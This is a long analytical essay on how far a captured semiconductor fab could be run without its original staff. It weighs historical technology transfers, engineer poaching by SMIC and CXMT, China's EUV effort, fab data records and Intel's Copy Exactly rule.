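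*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measures how the licences affected American inventors. It sorts nearly 130,000 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which included at least one licensed German patent. Americans went on to patent about 20% more in the licensed fields, relative to the others. The same test on French inventors, who could not use the licences, found no effect. At Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, licences that the firm held itself raised its inventiveness about four times as much as licences held by other firms, which suggests that it learnt by making the products.

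The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. One reason is that a patent often leaves out what a newcomer needs. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent and failed. Du Pont didn't rely on the documents alone, and around 1920 it hired several dye chemists away from the German firm Bayer. Patent counts measure invention, not production, so they don't show how soon American factories matched German quality.

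Ammonia was harder. The German firm BASF had left critical details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, out of its patent application, and after the war it refused to license the process. *First Steps* (Travis, 2021) describes how American officers visited BASF's plant at Oppau in 1919 and probably took samples of its catalysts without permission. With the samples, the patents and a capable staff, a government laboratory in Washington needed just over five years to solve most of the problems. From 1924, American firms received its design for a plant making three tons a day free of charge, but at that scale the ammonia cost too much to use in fertiliser.

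Du Pont got further by acquiring a process from people who had it working. The Italian chemist Luigi Casale had developed his own method by 1920, using up to four times BASF's pressure. Unlike BASF, he was keen to license his process, and he supplied clients with converters and compressors made in Italy. Du Pont had to go to court to acquire the American rights in 1927, but Casale's process made it the country's leader in high-pressure chemistry. Missing know-how was not the only reason for the slow start, since the United States already had cheap nitrogen from Chile and its own coking ovens. Casale and a French rival also found different routes to the same product within about ten years of BASF's first plant.

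### Collecting German technology after 1945

After the Second World War the Allies controlled Germany's documents, factories and technicians. American teams screened about three billion pages of German papers and selected tens of millions to turn into reports. O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how Britain sent industrial experts to German plants to write reports that any British firm could use. Officials put competitors on the same team so that each would stop the others from keeping the best discoveries to themselves. The reports seem to have been good, since the head of the American programme said he envied them and the Soviet Union bought every one, spending more than $400,000 a year.

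British firms found that they could not work from the reports on German plants. Courtaulds, a textile and chemical company, had sent a team to a plant owned by the German chemical company IG Farben, but it still told officials that the information it needed for a new factory "can only be obtained from the Dormagen technicians". By October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, agreed that newcomers to a process, particularly firms with limited research facilities, could not set it up from the reports.

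The firms had a selfish reason to complain, since every rival could read a report, whereas a German technician on one firm's payroll, or an engineer it had placed in a German plant, helped that firm alone. But the officials reluctantly reached the same conclusion. They had designed the programme to serve whole industries and thought it wrong in principle to favour particular companies. From July 1946 they changed the rules to let firms put their own investigators in German plants for long periods, with less report writing.

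The other Allies used different mixes of documents, machines and people. French officials feared that German scientists would be "practically sterile" if removed from their surroundings, so France sent students to train in German institutes and brought German experts to visit French factories. The Soviet Union did some of this too, but it also shipped home entire buildings, with their equipment and many of their workers, willing or not.

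*Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (Cassidy, 2019) reviews O'Reagan's book on all four occupation zones, which concludes that the transfer succeeded only in part. Much of the technology was already known abroad. Many microfilms went unread because nobody had indexed them, and many of the displaced scientists had too little to do. The Soviet Union never put up many of the buildings it had shipped, because it lacked the blueprints rather than the skill. An occupier of TSMC's fabs would have a similar problem if the staff had erased the recipes before leaving.

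American engineers did make full use of German advances in aerospace and chemical manufacturing, where the United States was already strong. O'Reagan argues from this history that governments should worry less about leaked data drives and do more to exchange scientists. That conclusion suits anyone who favours open borders for researchers, but the British files support the point about leaked data fairly well.

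### Zeiss and the bombed laboratories

Zeiss, the optical company in Jena, looks like a clean test because its specialists and machinery were separated. American troops held Jena for some weeks in 1945, and when they handed it to the Soviet army they took several dozen managers and scientists with them. The group regarded its knowledge as the firm's main capital, wrote off the factory in Jena and started again at Oberkochen in West Germany. According to the website Crypto Museum, the Soviet Union relocated most of the Jena production site to Kiev, where it became the Arsenal factory.

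But the Soviet Union took people as well. A report that the CIA marked as unevaluated describes specialists who went there in 1945 and 1946 and later returned to Jena. The Russians ordered the Jena plant to give each of them a higher post than before. TRA, who runs a hobbyist website on East German cameras, writes that the Soviets also took staff from Zeiss Ikon, a sister company in Dresden, to set up its Contax camera line in Kiev. The Kiev factory had German machines and, for a time, German teachers. In the 1980s it was still making close variants of the 1930s Contax, so it had learnt to run the line but had done little to develop the camera further.

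Both halves of Zeiss recovered. The Jena works lost machines and many leading specialists but kept much of its ordinary workforce. Schramm (2005), in *Präzision als Leitbild*, compared lasers, microscopes and surveying instruments from the two firms up to 1990 and found that precision remained a guiding ideal in Oberkochen, while Jena broke with it around 1970. Because that was 25 years after the split, central planning seems a more likely cause than the loss of specialists.

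The Zeiss business that a few dozen uprooted specialists founded in Oberkochen now makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and is one of the hardest suppliers in the chip industry to replace. Its founders could buy new machine tools, hire skilled Germans and sell across the West. TSMC engineers who escaped to Arizona or Japan might do something similar with ASML's help. The history of Zeiss is weaker evidence about what happens to whoever holds a factory without its staff, because the Soviet Union stripped the plant instead of trying to run it.

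*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) better separates the effects of losing people from those of losing equipment. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German and Austrian universities between 1933 and 1940, and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings between 1942 and 1945. Both kinds of loss varied widely between departments. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. Waldinger counted publications in leading journals by physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates from 1926 to 1980 to measure how far each department's output fell and how soon it recovered.

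Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, and losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ.) The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, mainly because they went on hiring weaker scientists. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' publications by about a third between 1933 and 1980, while bombing reduced publications in the departments it hit by about 6% between 1944 and 1980.

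The comparison with chipmaking is imperfect. The dismissed scientists were far better than average, since the 15% of physicists who were dismissed had received 64% of the citations to work published before 1933, so losing a random 10% of a staff would hurt less. Science at that time also needed little expensive equipment, and West Germany could pay to rebuild its laboratories, whereas an occupier could not order a replacement for a broken EUV machine. The finding that hiring gets worse after good people leave probably does apply to chips, because engineers with a choice of employers would rather learn from the best.

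### Chip technology that Taiwan and China bought

In chipmaking, the recorded transfers were made by agreement. In 1976 the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese government laboratory, licensed a process from RCA, an American electronics company. ITRI sent about 40 engineers to RCA's plants, some for most of a year, to learn design, manufacturing, testing and plant management. They returned to run a pilot plant in Hsinchu, which opened in 1977 and soon had better yields than RCA. ITRI spun off UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987, and former trainees eventually took top positions at both companies.

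RCA's process was well behind the best of its day, and the company was losing interest in chips, so it had little reason to hold anything back. The trainees were also well chosen, and several had American degrees. Under those conditions, a few dozen people carried the know-how for a complete but outdated process across the Pacific in about two years. UMC later trained Fujian Jinhua, whose production plans collapsed when UMC's engineers and the American suppliers left at the same time.

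China spent more on hardware, with less success. In the 1970s and 1980s, ministries, local governments and factories bought equipment for about two dozen chip production lines, much of it secondhand. By the usual account, only a few of the lines ran properly. The best-known success was a state factory in Wuxi that bought a complete line from Toshiba, with the technology to run it, and made chips for television sets.

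Besides lacking machines and know-how, Chinese chip projects faced Western export controls that kept out the newest equipment and state approvals that took years. Project 908, which Beijing launched in 1990, was meant to give the Wuxi factory a modern line with a process from the American company Lucent. Production began only in the late 1990s, when the process was several generations old, and the plant made a few hundred wafers a month instead of the planned 12,000. In 1998 the factory handed the line to a team led by Peter Chen, a manager from Taiwan's chip industry, who ran it as a foundry and broke even within about a year and a half.

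That is about the closest the chip industry has come to testing new people on the same machines. It is only one plant, and the new managers changed its customers and incentives as well as its engineering. Still, the plant went from near idleness to normal business with largely the same equipment under people who knew how to run a fab. In Project 909, which followed, the Japanese company NEC supplied the process and many of the managers from the start for a new plant in Shanghai, Hua Hong NEC, which began production in 1999.

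### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber is the strongest evidence that machines can be useful without the people who made them. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, later let them escape through Iran, and kept the aircraft. Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one apart piece by piece, flew another and kept a third for reference. They had no drawings from Boeing and no help from its staff.

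Even the aluminium sheet was a problem, because American mills rolled it in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres. The engineers had to choose a new thickness for part after part without making the aircraft too heavy or too weak. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order, and Soviet factories built roughly 850 of them.

Tupolev had been designing large bombers since the 1920s, and Soviet industry had built tens of thousands of aircraft during the war. His team knew what most of the parts were for and used Soviet substitutes for those they couldn't copy, including the engines and guns. Measuring an aircraft also reveals more about how to build it than measuring a finished chip does. Ahmad and Wagner could measure the wires in SMIC's newest process by slicing up a phone processor, but they could not learn from the slices which gas flows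 and temperatures had made the wires. A captured fab would still have those settings in its machines, so it would be more useful to copy from than a captured chip.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, entered service around 1949, and within two years Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. Copying closed most of a large gap quickly, but it still took long enough to leave the Soviet air force with the previous generation of bomber. Being a generation behind might be acceptable for AI chips, since a country that could make large numbers of processors on TSMC's second-newest process would be far ahead of where SMIC is now.

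### Why some attempts worked

In almost every case the new owners learnt to use what they had taken, and the main difference was how long it took. Tupolev's engineers and the RCA trainees needed about two years. The American ammonia laboratory needed five, the machines-only steel plants took seven to reach their peak, and the American chemists who worked from German patents took eight or nine to get the full benefit. These figures are only a rough guide, because they measure different endpoints and because successful copies, such as Tupolev's copy of the B-29, are better remembered than failed ones. But none of the cases suggests that a new owner is likely to get results within six months without help.

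The fast learners either had teachers or already knew most of the job. That suggests some parts of a captured fab would be easier to run than others. SMIC's engineers work with immersion machines every day, so on TSMC's 7 nm lines they would be in roughly the position Tupolev was in with the B-29. They have never run EUV in production, so on the 3 nm and 2 nm lines they would be closer to the steelworkers at Tangshan, who had the machine and the blueprints but had not been shown many of the things they needed to know.

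The people who bring know-how may not have to stay permanently for the gains to last. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) covers more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent who went to Soviet Karelia between 1931 and 1933, on two-year contracts, to work in its timber industry. Output per worker at the enterprises they joined rose by about 60% relative to similar firms in a neighbouring region. The gain lasted at least until 1938, when the data end, although by then many of the foreigners had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. The study can't separate the effect of what they taught from that of the technology that came with them. The gains were larger where the local workers were better educated and where they shared a language with the newcomers.

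Engineers from Shanghai and Hsinchu share a language, and the mainland engineers would arrive with far more training than the Karelian loggers had. Two or three years of cooperation from part of TSMC's workforce might therefore be enough to pass on lasting skills. The Finns, however, had volunteered, and many believed in the country they were helping to build. The Russians could order German specialists to Kiev, but an engineer working under orders can answer every question truthfully without offering anything more, as the rival laser builders did with visitors they did not want to help.

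## How much know-how moves when engineers change employers

Engineers who change employers for two or three times their old pay have more reason to share what they know than specialists working under an army's orders. Chinese chip companies have hired people from TSMC, Samsung and ASML on generous terms for years, while the machines stayed with their old employers. If know-how is the binding constraint, these hires should have brought much of their old firms' advantage with them.

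### Measuring what a new hire brings

Patents let researchers follow engineers between firms, because each patent names its inventors and cites the earlier inventions it builds on. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used patents to study which moves by engineers from American to foreign firms led the new employer to draw on the old employer's technology. They used negative binomial regression, which suits skewed counts such as citations. Knowledge was more likely to follow engineers when the new firm wasn't yet committed to its own line of technology, when their expertise was far from the firm's, and when they worked outside its core business. Moves abroad transferred about as much knowledge as moves within the United States.

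By that reasoning, a newcomer can learn more from a TSMC engineer than an established rival can. But patents record inventions, and engineers rarely patent knowledge such as why a chamber sheds particles after cleaning. Poached engineers are also unusual. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM inventors, found that the quality of their work was one factor in who moved. An occupier of Taiwan would get the engineers who stayed, who might know less than those SMIC would have recruited. Knowledge also flows back to the former employer. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, chip firms that lose employees become more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them.

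Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, studied something closer to the factory floor. They asked why some chipmakers learn so much faster than others, and whether the way each firm chose, trained and deployed its staff explained the difference. A simplified version of such a learning curve is:

defect density = D₀ × V^(−b)

V is how many times more wafers the fab has run than when it started, D₀ is the defect density at the start, and b is the speed of learning, which can vary with staffing. Firms learnt faster if they screened applicants, required more education and trained people well. Firms with high staff turnover did worse than their rivals. Hiring outsiders with industry experience slowed learning.

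In a hypothetical example, a small slowdown in learning could cut a fab's output of working AI processors by two-fifths. Suppose a process starts at one defect per square centimetre and the fab then runs 100 times as many wafers. If b is 0.30, defect density falls to 0.25 and, under the random-defect model, about 13% of 8 cm² processors work. If b is 0.25, defect density falls only to 0.32 and about 8% work.

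Veterans may slow a fab down because they bring habits that suited another fab's machines. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research by Pham and co-authors on a related problem, in which staff may resist a newcomer's approach if their firm's ways of working fit tightly together. The cause could also run the other way, if firms that are already learning slowly hire veterans in the hope of learning faster.

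I would not read Hatch and Dyer's result as evidence that TSMC veterans were useless to SMIC.

Their firms mostly hired from others in the same industry, whereas SMIC hired engineers from TSMC, which was several years ahead. A fab can learn less from engineers whose previous employer was no more advanced than it is.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song is the best-known engineer to have left TSMC for a rival, and he has since worked for two. He took his doctorate at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, a co-inventor of the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the wafer like a fin so that the gate can control it from three sides. He spent about 17 years at TSMC and became one of its senior research managers. He left in 2009, taught for a time at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011.

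Samsung was then well behind TSMC as a contract chipmaker, but by early 2015 it was mass-producing 14 nm FinFET chips, some months before TSMC began mass-producing its equivalent. Samsung also won part of the order for that year's iPhone processor. TSMC sued Liang. According to Taiwan's CommonWealth magazine, a technical comparison that TSMC had commissioned found that Samsung's transistors had become more like TSMC's with each generation. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ban on his working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

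TSMC paid for that comparison, and Samsung had other advantages. It had developed processes jointly with IBM for years, had done its own FinFET research, and could outspend almost anyone. TSMC also chose to release a 20 nm process without FinFETs before moving to them, which gave Samsung an opening. Liang probably helped Samsung choose a good route and avoid dead ends, but nobody outside the company can say how many months he saved.

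SMIC had fewer advantages, so his effect there is easier to see. He became co-chief executive in October 2017, when SMIC was still struggling with parts of its 28 nm process, and 14 nm production began in late 2019. In December 2020 he threatened to resign because the board was bringing in Chiang Shang-yi, who had once run TSMC's research, as vice chairman. In his leaked letter, he credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers with taking SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years. He counted this as five generations and said it would take most companies ten years or more. He also wrote that early work on 5 nm and 3 nm had begun and was waiting for EUV machines. He stayed, and received a large pay rise and a flat worth 22.5 million yuan.

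Liang's main claim holds up, since SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, though people who threaten to resign tend to overstate their achievements. He was not the only cause of SMIC's progress. The company had been working on 14 nm with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec since 2015, and until late 2020 it could buy nearly every machine it needed except EUV.

In the six years since the letter, SMIC has advanced only from 7 nm to N+3. Each generation is harder than the last, and American controls have covered more equipment since 2020. Still, the slowdown came at the point where TSMC and Samsung switched to EUV, as we would expect if machinery were the constraint. We would expect much the same if know-how were the constraint. Liang, SMIC's best-known recruit, left TSMC long before it used EUV in production and left Samsung about a year before it did, so his experience ended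 at about the point where SMIC's machines fell short.

### Taiwanese engineers in China

SMIC began by hiring many people at once. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American engineer who had spent about 20 years at Texas Instruments, founded it in Shanghai in 2000. TSMC later said in a lawsuit that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees, and accused it of taking trade secrets. The first fab was running about 13 months after construction began. Within five years SMIC was one of the world's largest foundries, though it lost money for much of its first decade. The recruits could use what they knew from the start because they had plenty of capital and modern foreign machines.

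The most quoted count of Taiwanese chip engineers in China is "more than 3,000", which Taiwan's Business Weekly published in 2019. That would be about 7.5% of the roughly 40,000 people who worked in chip research and development in Taiwan at the time. This rough count covers the chip industry broadly, including chip designers who have never run a fab, and doesn't show how many engineers returned to Taiwan after a few years.

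Nikkei reported in August 2020 that two new companies, HSMC in Wuhan and QXIC in Jinan, had each hired more than 50 people from TSMC, some for two and a half times their old pay. Fifty people is enough for five in each of the nine process specialities that TSMC lists for its American fabs, and five for integration and yield. That might be enough to train a local workforce, but not to run a fab day and night.

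HSMC never made a chip. Its founders set it up in 2017 and planned to spend 128 billion yuan (about $18 billion) on making 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. In 2019 they hired Chiang Shang-yi as chief executive. That December the company held a ceremony to welcome an immersion DUV machine from ASML, and within weeks it had pledged the machine, still unused, to a local bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. The main shareholder had not provided the capital it had promised, and contractors stopped work. Chiang left in 2020 and later called the experience a nightmare. The city took over the company, which dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021.

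HSMC's failure is poor evidence that poaching TSMC engineers doesn't work, though people often cite it, because the engineers never had a fab to work in. It is better evidence of how much a famous recruit can do on his own. Chiang had been senior to Liang at TSMC and knew at least as much about running research there, but Liang joined a company with working fabs and thousands of engineers, while Chiang joined one that couldn't pay its builders.

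### Korean engineers and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors have reconstructed much of what moved from Samsung to the memory maker CXMT. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, relays a JoongAng Ilbo newspaper account of an appeal by a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon. He joined Samsung in 1987 and estimated the cost of fab equipment. In 2015 the interpreter for CXMT's technology chief recruited him to plan the company's equipment purchases in Hefei. Other Samsung engineers followed, for at least twice their old salary after tax.

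By Jeon's account, CXMT's first process plan for 18 nm DRAM was poor. A process plan lists which machine does what to the wafer, in what order and under what conditions. CXMT's plan improved when an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on process architecture for Samsung's 18 nm DRAM, arrived. Investigators found that Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 sheets of notebook paper in September 2016. CXMT then quickly completed its 615-step plan and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards.

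If Park's notes covered all 615 steps, he fitted about 51 onto each sheet, or roughly a line per step. Notes that short would mean little to someone who had never worked on the process, but a former Samsung engineer could fill in the rest from memory.

Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had brought in a stolen plan. They say the Samsung veterans developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. If so, a group of engineers can rebuild a process of several hundred steps largely from memory, and searching them for documents would not prevent it. If the prosecutors are right, the engineers relied heavily on a few stolen pages, which were useful only to people with the expertise to understand them.

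Jeon told the court he was "100% certain" that the plan was Samsung's. He inferred this from CXMT's single order for 1.5 trillion won of equipment in 2018, which he said no company would place without a plan it knew would work. He was a cost planner, and he had denied everything until he appealed against a seven-year sentence, so he had a motive to please the judges. But his reasoning about the order is plausible, because a company without a proven plan has to buy machines a few at a time and test them before it can buy a whole line.

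Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing the 18 nm process. Prosecutors say that three members of CXMT's second development team each received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years. Ten engineers at the top of that range would have cost 30 billion won, less than 2% of what Samsung spent. Recruitment was clearly cheap by comparison, but it was slow. Prosecutors say CXMT started mass-producing 18 nm DRAM in 2023, seven years after Samsung.

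Besides Korean engineers, CXMT had state money, foreign machines, and technical files that it said it had obtained from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Even if the engineers saved it years, they may be only one reason for its success. Their knowledge may also have had limits. For example, a plan for 18 nm DRAM would not have taught CXMT to stack memory dies, and its inexperience with stacking still makes much of its HBM defective.

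CXMT tried to hide its Korean hires. Some signed on with a fertiliser company it had set up or travelled to Hefei through other cities, and executives referred to Samsung by the code name "Yellow Mountain". Taiwanese investigators said in 2025 that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as a front to open an office in Taiwan and recruit there. Published counts of engineers in China are therefore likely to be too low, and studies based on patents will miss people whose employers hide them.

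### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Fab engineers who change employers use their skills on machines that the new employer can buy. No Chinese company can buy an EUV machine, so engineers from ASML would have to help build one. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret attempt to do this. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip.

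The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers and scientists, who knew sensitive details and had fewer ties to the company after leaving. One veteran received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. At work, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Since 2019 China had been offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. Two Chinese ASML employees in the Netherlands said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes.

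The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese lithography companies. About 100 recent graduates work on copying components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera at each desk films them taking parts apart and putting them back together, and those who succeed earn a bonus. The graduates can learn and record things this way that no manual explains, but they can't learn from the parts alone why ASML made them as it did.

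Reuters' sources said that the Chinese EUV prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not get optics like those made by Zeiss. An institute in Changchun got the machine working by combining the EUV light with a Chinese optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. The former ASML staff therefore seem to have brought ASML's know-how but not Zeiss's skill in making mirrors. One prominent recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his group in Shanghai applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

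The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Volume production would come later still. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and in 2008 AMD and IBM used an early ASML machine to print one layer of a working test chip. Commercial chips followed only in 2019. If China took as long over that last stage, a working chip in 2030 would put commercial production in about 2041. China should be quicker, because its engineers know that the design works and can examine parts of the finished product. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timeline was in doubt.

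Others found the prototype much less impressive. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, van Gerven (2025) pointed out that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried, and that a machine without proper optics and masks is a long way from making chips. According to Asia Times, the Global Times, which is close to the Communist Party, dismissed the Reuters story as a sign of Western unease. But Asia Times also notes that Chinese media had reported months earlier that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in nearby Dongguan, with more than 3,000 researchers working on various kinds of chipmaking equipment. The reports give different locations but agree that Huawei and the Changchun institute were involved, so a prototype likely exists.

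A year later, there is still no sign that the machine has made a chip. James described it in August 2026 as a prototype with no chips. The EUV light source that another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed in October has too little power, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, also reports problems with its long-term stability.

ASML gave the Americans a list of its EUV machines to support its denial that one had reached China. The list showed 314 running, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The list and the Reuters story can both be right, because a count of whole machines doesn't cover loose parts.

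### Why hiring ASML's engineers may not be enough

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, explain why a team of recruits might get as far as the Shenzhen prototype and then stall. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. Each must work amid heat, vibration and contamination from the others, within tolerances often smaller than an atom. A light source that works well on a bench may disturb the mirrors inside the machine. ASML and its suppliers learnt to manage such effects through decades of testing and failure, and no single person knows all of it. ASML also compartmentalises its engineers' knowledge, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*.

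Keeping a finished machine running takes a lot of skill. An ASML support engineer trains for almost a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. One of them felt a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose that would have stopped the machine if it had burst. ASML has about 10,000 such people inside its customers' fabs. Some of them would probably be more useful to an occupier of Taiwan than the light source experts China has been hiring.

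Gilli and colleagues' argument is convincing about individual recruits, but less so about a state that hires dozens of them, gives them thousands of colleagues and is willing to wait ten years. Their best evidence is that China has not caught up even with the immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s, although it could buy older machines of that kind to study. They also call talent a critical bottleneck and want Western governments to discourage recruitment, so they evidently think the hires have some value.

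*China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals working for equipment makers outside China. They returned to China at low rates, but those who did often got top jobs and brought valuable skills. The count is several years old, and Reuters' sources describe covert hiring that it could not have included.

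### Has recruitment failed?

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in November 2026 that China was still 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology because it lacked EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He has an interest in saying this, because he wants permission to keep selling older machines to China and argues that a total ban would speed up Chinese development. If he is roughly right, two decades of recruiting have not closed the gap. SMIC's record is a little more encouraging for the recruiters.

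| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–2022 | 3–4 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, if N+3 counts | 5 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | Not yet | 4 years and growing |

Liang joined SMIC between the dates in the first two rows, and the lag stayed at about four years. Keeping pace was an achievement, because TSMC was also advancing and SMIC had to make the difficult change to FinFETs in those years. GlobalFoundries, a larger American-based foundry with access to the same machines, gave up on 7 nm in 2018. Recruits from TSMC probably deserve a good part of the credit for SMIC's progress. Below 7 nm, the table makes SMIC look closer to TSMC than it is, since N+3 is only slightly denser than TSMC's improved 7 nm process and SMIC makes far fewer wafers.

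How far recruited engineers can take a company seems to depend on its equipment. Engineers from Taiwan and South Korea brought SMIC and CXMT to within a few years of the leaders when the companies could buy the machines they needed. Former ASML engineers, who had to build a lithography machine, have got as far as producing light in six years. The comparison is partly unfair to the ASML group, because creating a supply chain is a bigger job than joining a fab, but that is also why machines are harder to replace than fab engineers.

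Once the machines are in place, a team contributes more than a famous individual. Former Samsung engineers joined CXMT one after another, and by Jeon's account the process plan came together quickly once Park added his knowledge to theirs. A senior recruit can still matter a lot when he tells a large staff which route to take, as Liang seems to have done at SMIC. Park's case suggests that the most valuable person may be an integration specialist little known outside the company.

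The engineers China has already hired would be less help in a captured 3 nm fab than one might expect from their number. Few of the 3,000 counted in 2019 can have run an EUV process at TSMC, which first used EUV in volume production that year. Anyone hired since then with that experience is of limited use to SMIC, which has no EUV machines, but would become one of its most valuable employees if China took control of a fab that has them.

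## How much chipmaking know-how can be written down or automated

An occupier with few people who had ever run EUV machines would still have the files in TSMC's fabs, unless the staff had erased them. If those files contain most of TSMC's know-how, whether the engineers stayed would matter less than Breckenfeld thought.

### What a fab has on file

A recipe is a file that a machine loads when wafers arrive. Fabs also store the order of the steps, each chamber's maintenance history, the sensor readings from each run and the measurements taken afterward. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a paper from March 2026, describes advanced processes in which a batch of wafers (a lot, usually 25) goes through 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Complete records for one lot take up 300 to 800 gigabytes, so a fab starting 30,000 wafers a month would generate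 360 to 960 terabytes in that time. Fabs used to archive only samples or summaries, so the files may not explain older problems.

Software also uses these records for statistical process control. It plots a measurement from each step, such as film thickness, and raises an alarm if the value falls more than three standard deviations from its average. A step running normally triggers a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. If a fab charts one measurement at each of 1,000 steps, each lot will set off two or three false alarms on average, and someone has to decide which alarms are real.

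Run-to-run control goes further and corrects the recipe between lots. Suppose an etching machine should cut 100 nm deep and the software believes it removes 2 nm a second, so it etches for 50 seconds. The measured depth is 96 nm, which means that the machine removed only 1.92 nm a second. The software then updates its estimate:

new estimate = λ × latest measurement + (1 − λ) × old estimate

With λ set to 0.5, the new estimate of the etch rate is 1.96 nm a second, so the machine etches the next lot for 51 seconds. The software corrects only part of the error because some of the error may be measurement noise. An engineer chose λ, perhaps after much trial and error, and a new crew would use the same value without having to understand it. But if the machine is slowing down because a part is wearing out, the software will keep lengthening the etch, hiding the fault until something else goes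 wrong.

Machine logs also record some knowledge that nobody meant to write down. For example, the manual may not mention that a technician runs three dummy wafers after each cleaning, but the machine's log will show it. Much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge could be recovered this way, though the logs won't show how the technician seated the chamber's seal.

### Copying what nobody can explain

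Intel found a way to transfer a manufacturing process to a new factory without first understanding all of it. Its engineers used to make improvements during the transfer, such as buying a newer machine or changing a recipe. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, concluded from Intel's 1-micron generation that such uncontrolled innovation can limit output. At the next generation, 0.8 micron, a new factory took about a year to match the original line's yields.

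Chip History's *Craig Barrett*, an interview with Intel's former chairman, traces the "Copy Exactly" rule to the company's manufacturing recovery in the 1980s. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless that was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. An engineer who proposed a pump with fewer bends, arguing that it gave the same pressure, was refused because the two pumps might behave differently as they aged or while the pressure was changing. The length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect. Collins's laser builders had a similar problem when they made an electrical lead too long without knowing that its length mattered.

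Engineers then compared the new line with the old one at four levels:

1. what goes into each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and power;
2. the result of each step, such as a film's thickness;
3. test structures that show whether a group of steps works together;
4. the finished chips.

If the lines differed at any level, Intel required the engineers to find the cause rather than offset the difference by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might upset a property that nobody was measuring. At 0.5 micron, two new factories matched the original line's yields from the start. A fault did appear in the metal wiring, but the lines differed so little that the engineers had only two possible causes to check. Within a week, they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

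In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive compared the company's factories to branches of McDonald's and said that they all had the same machines, paint and tiles. He said the rule "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they wanted to adjust things locally.

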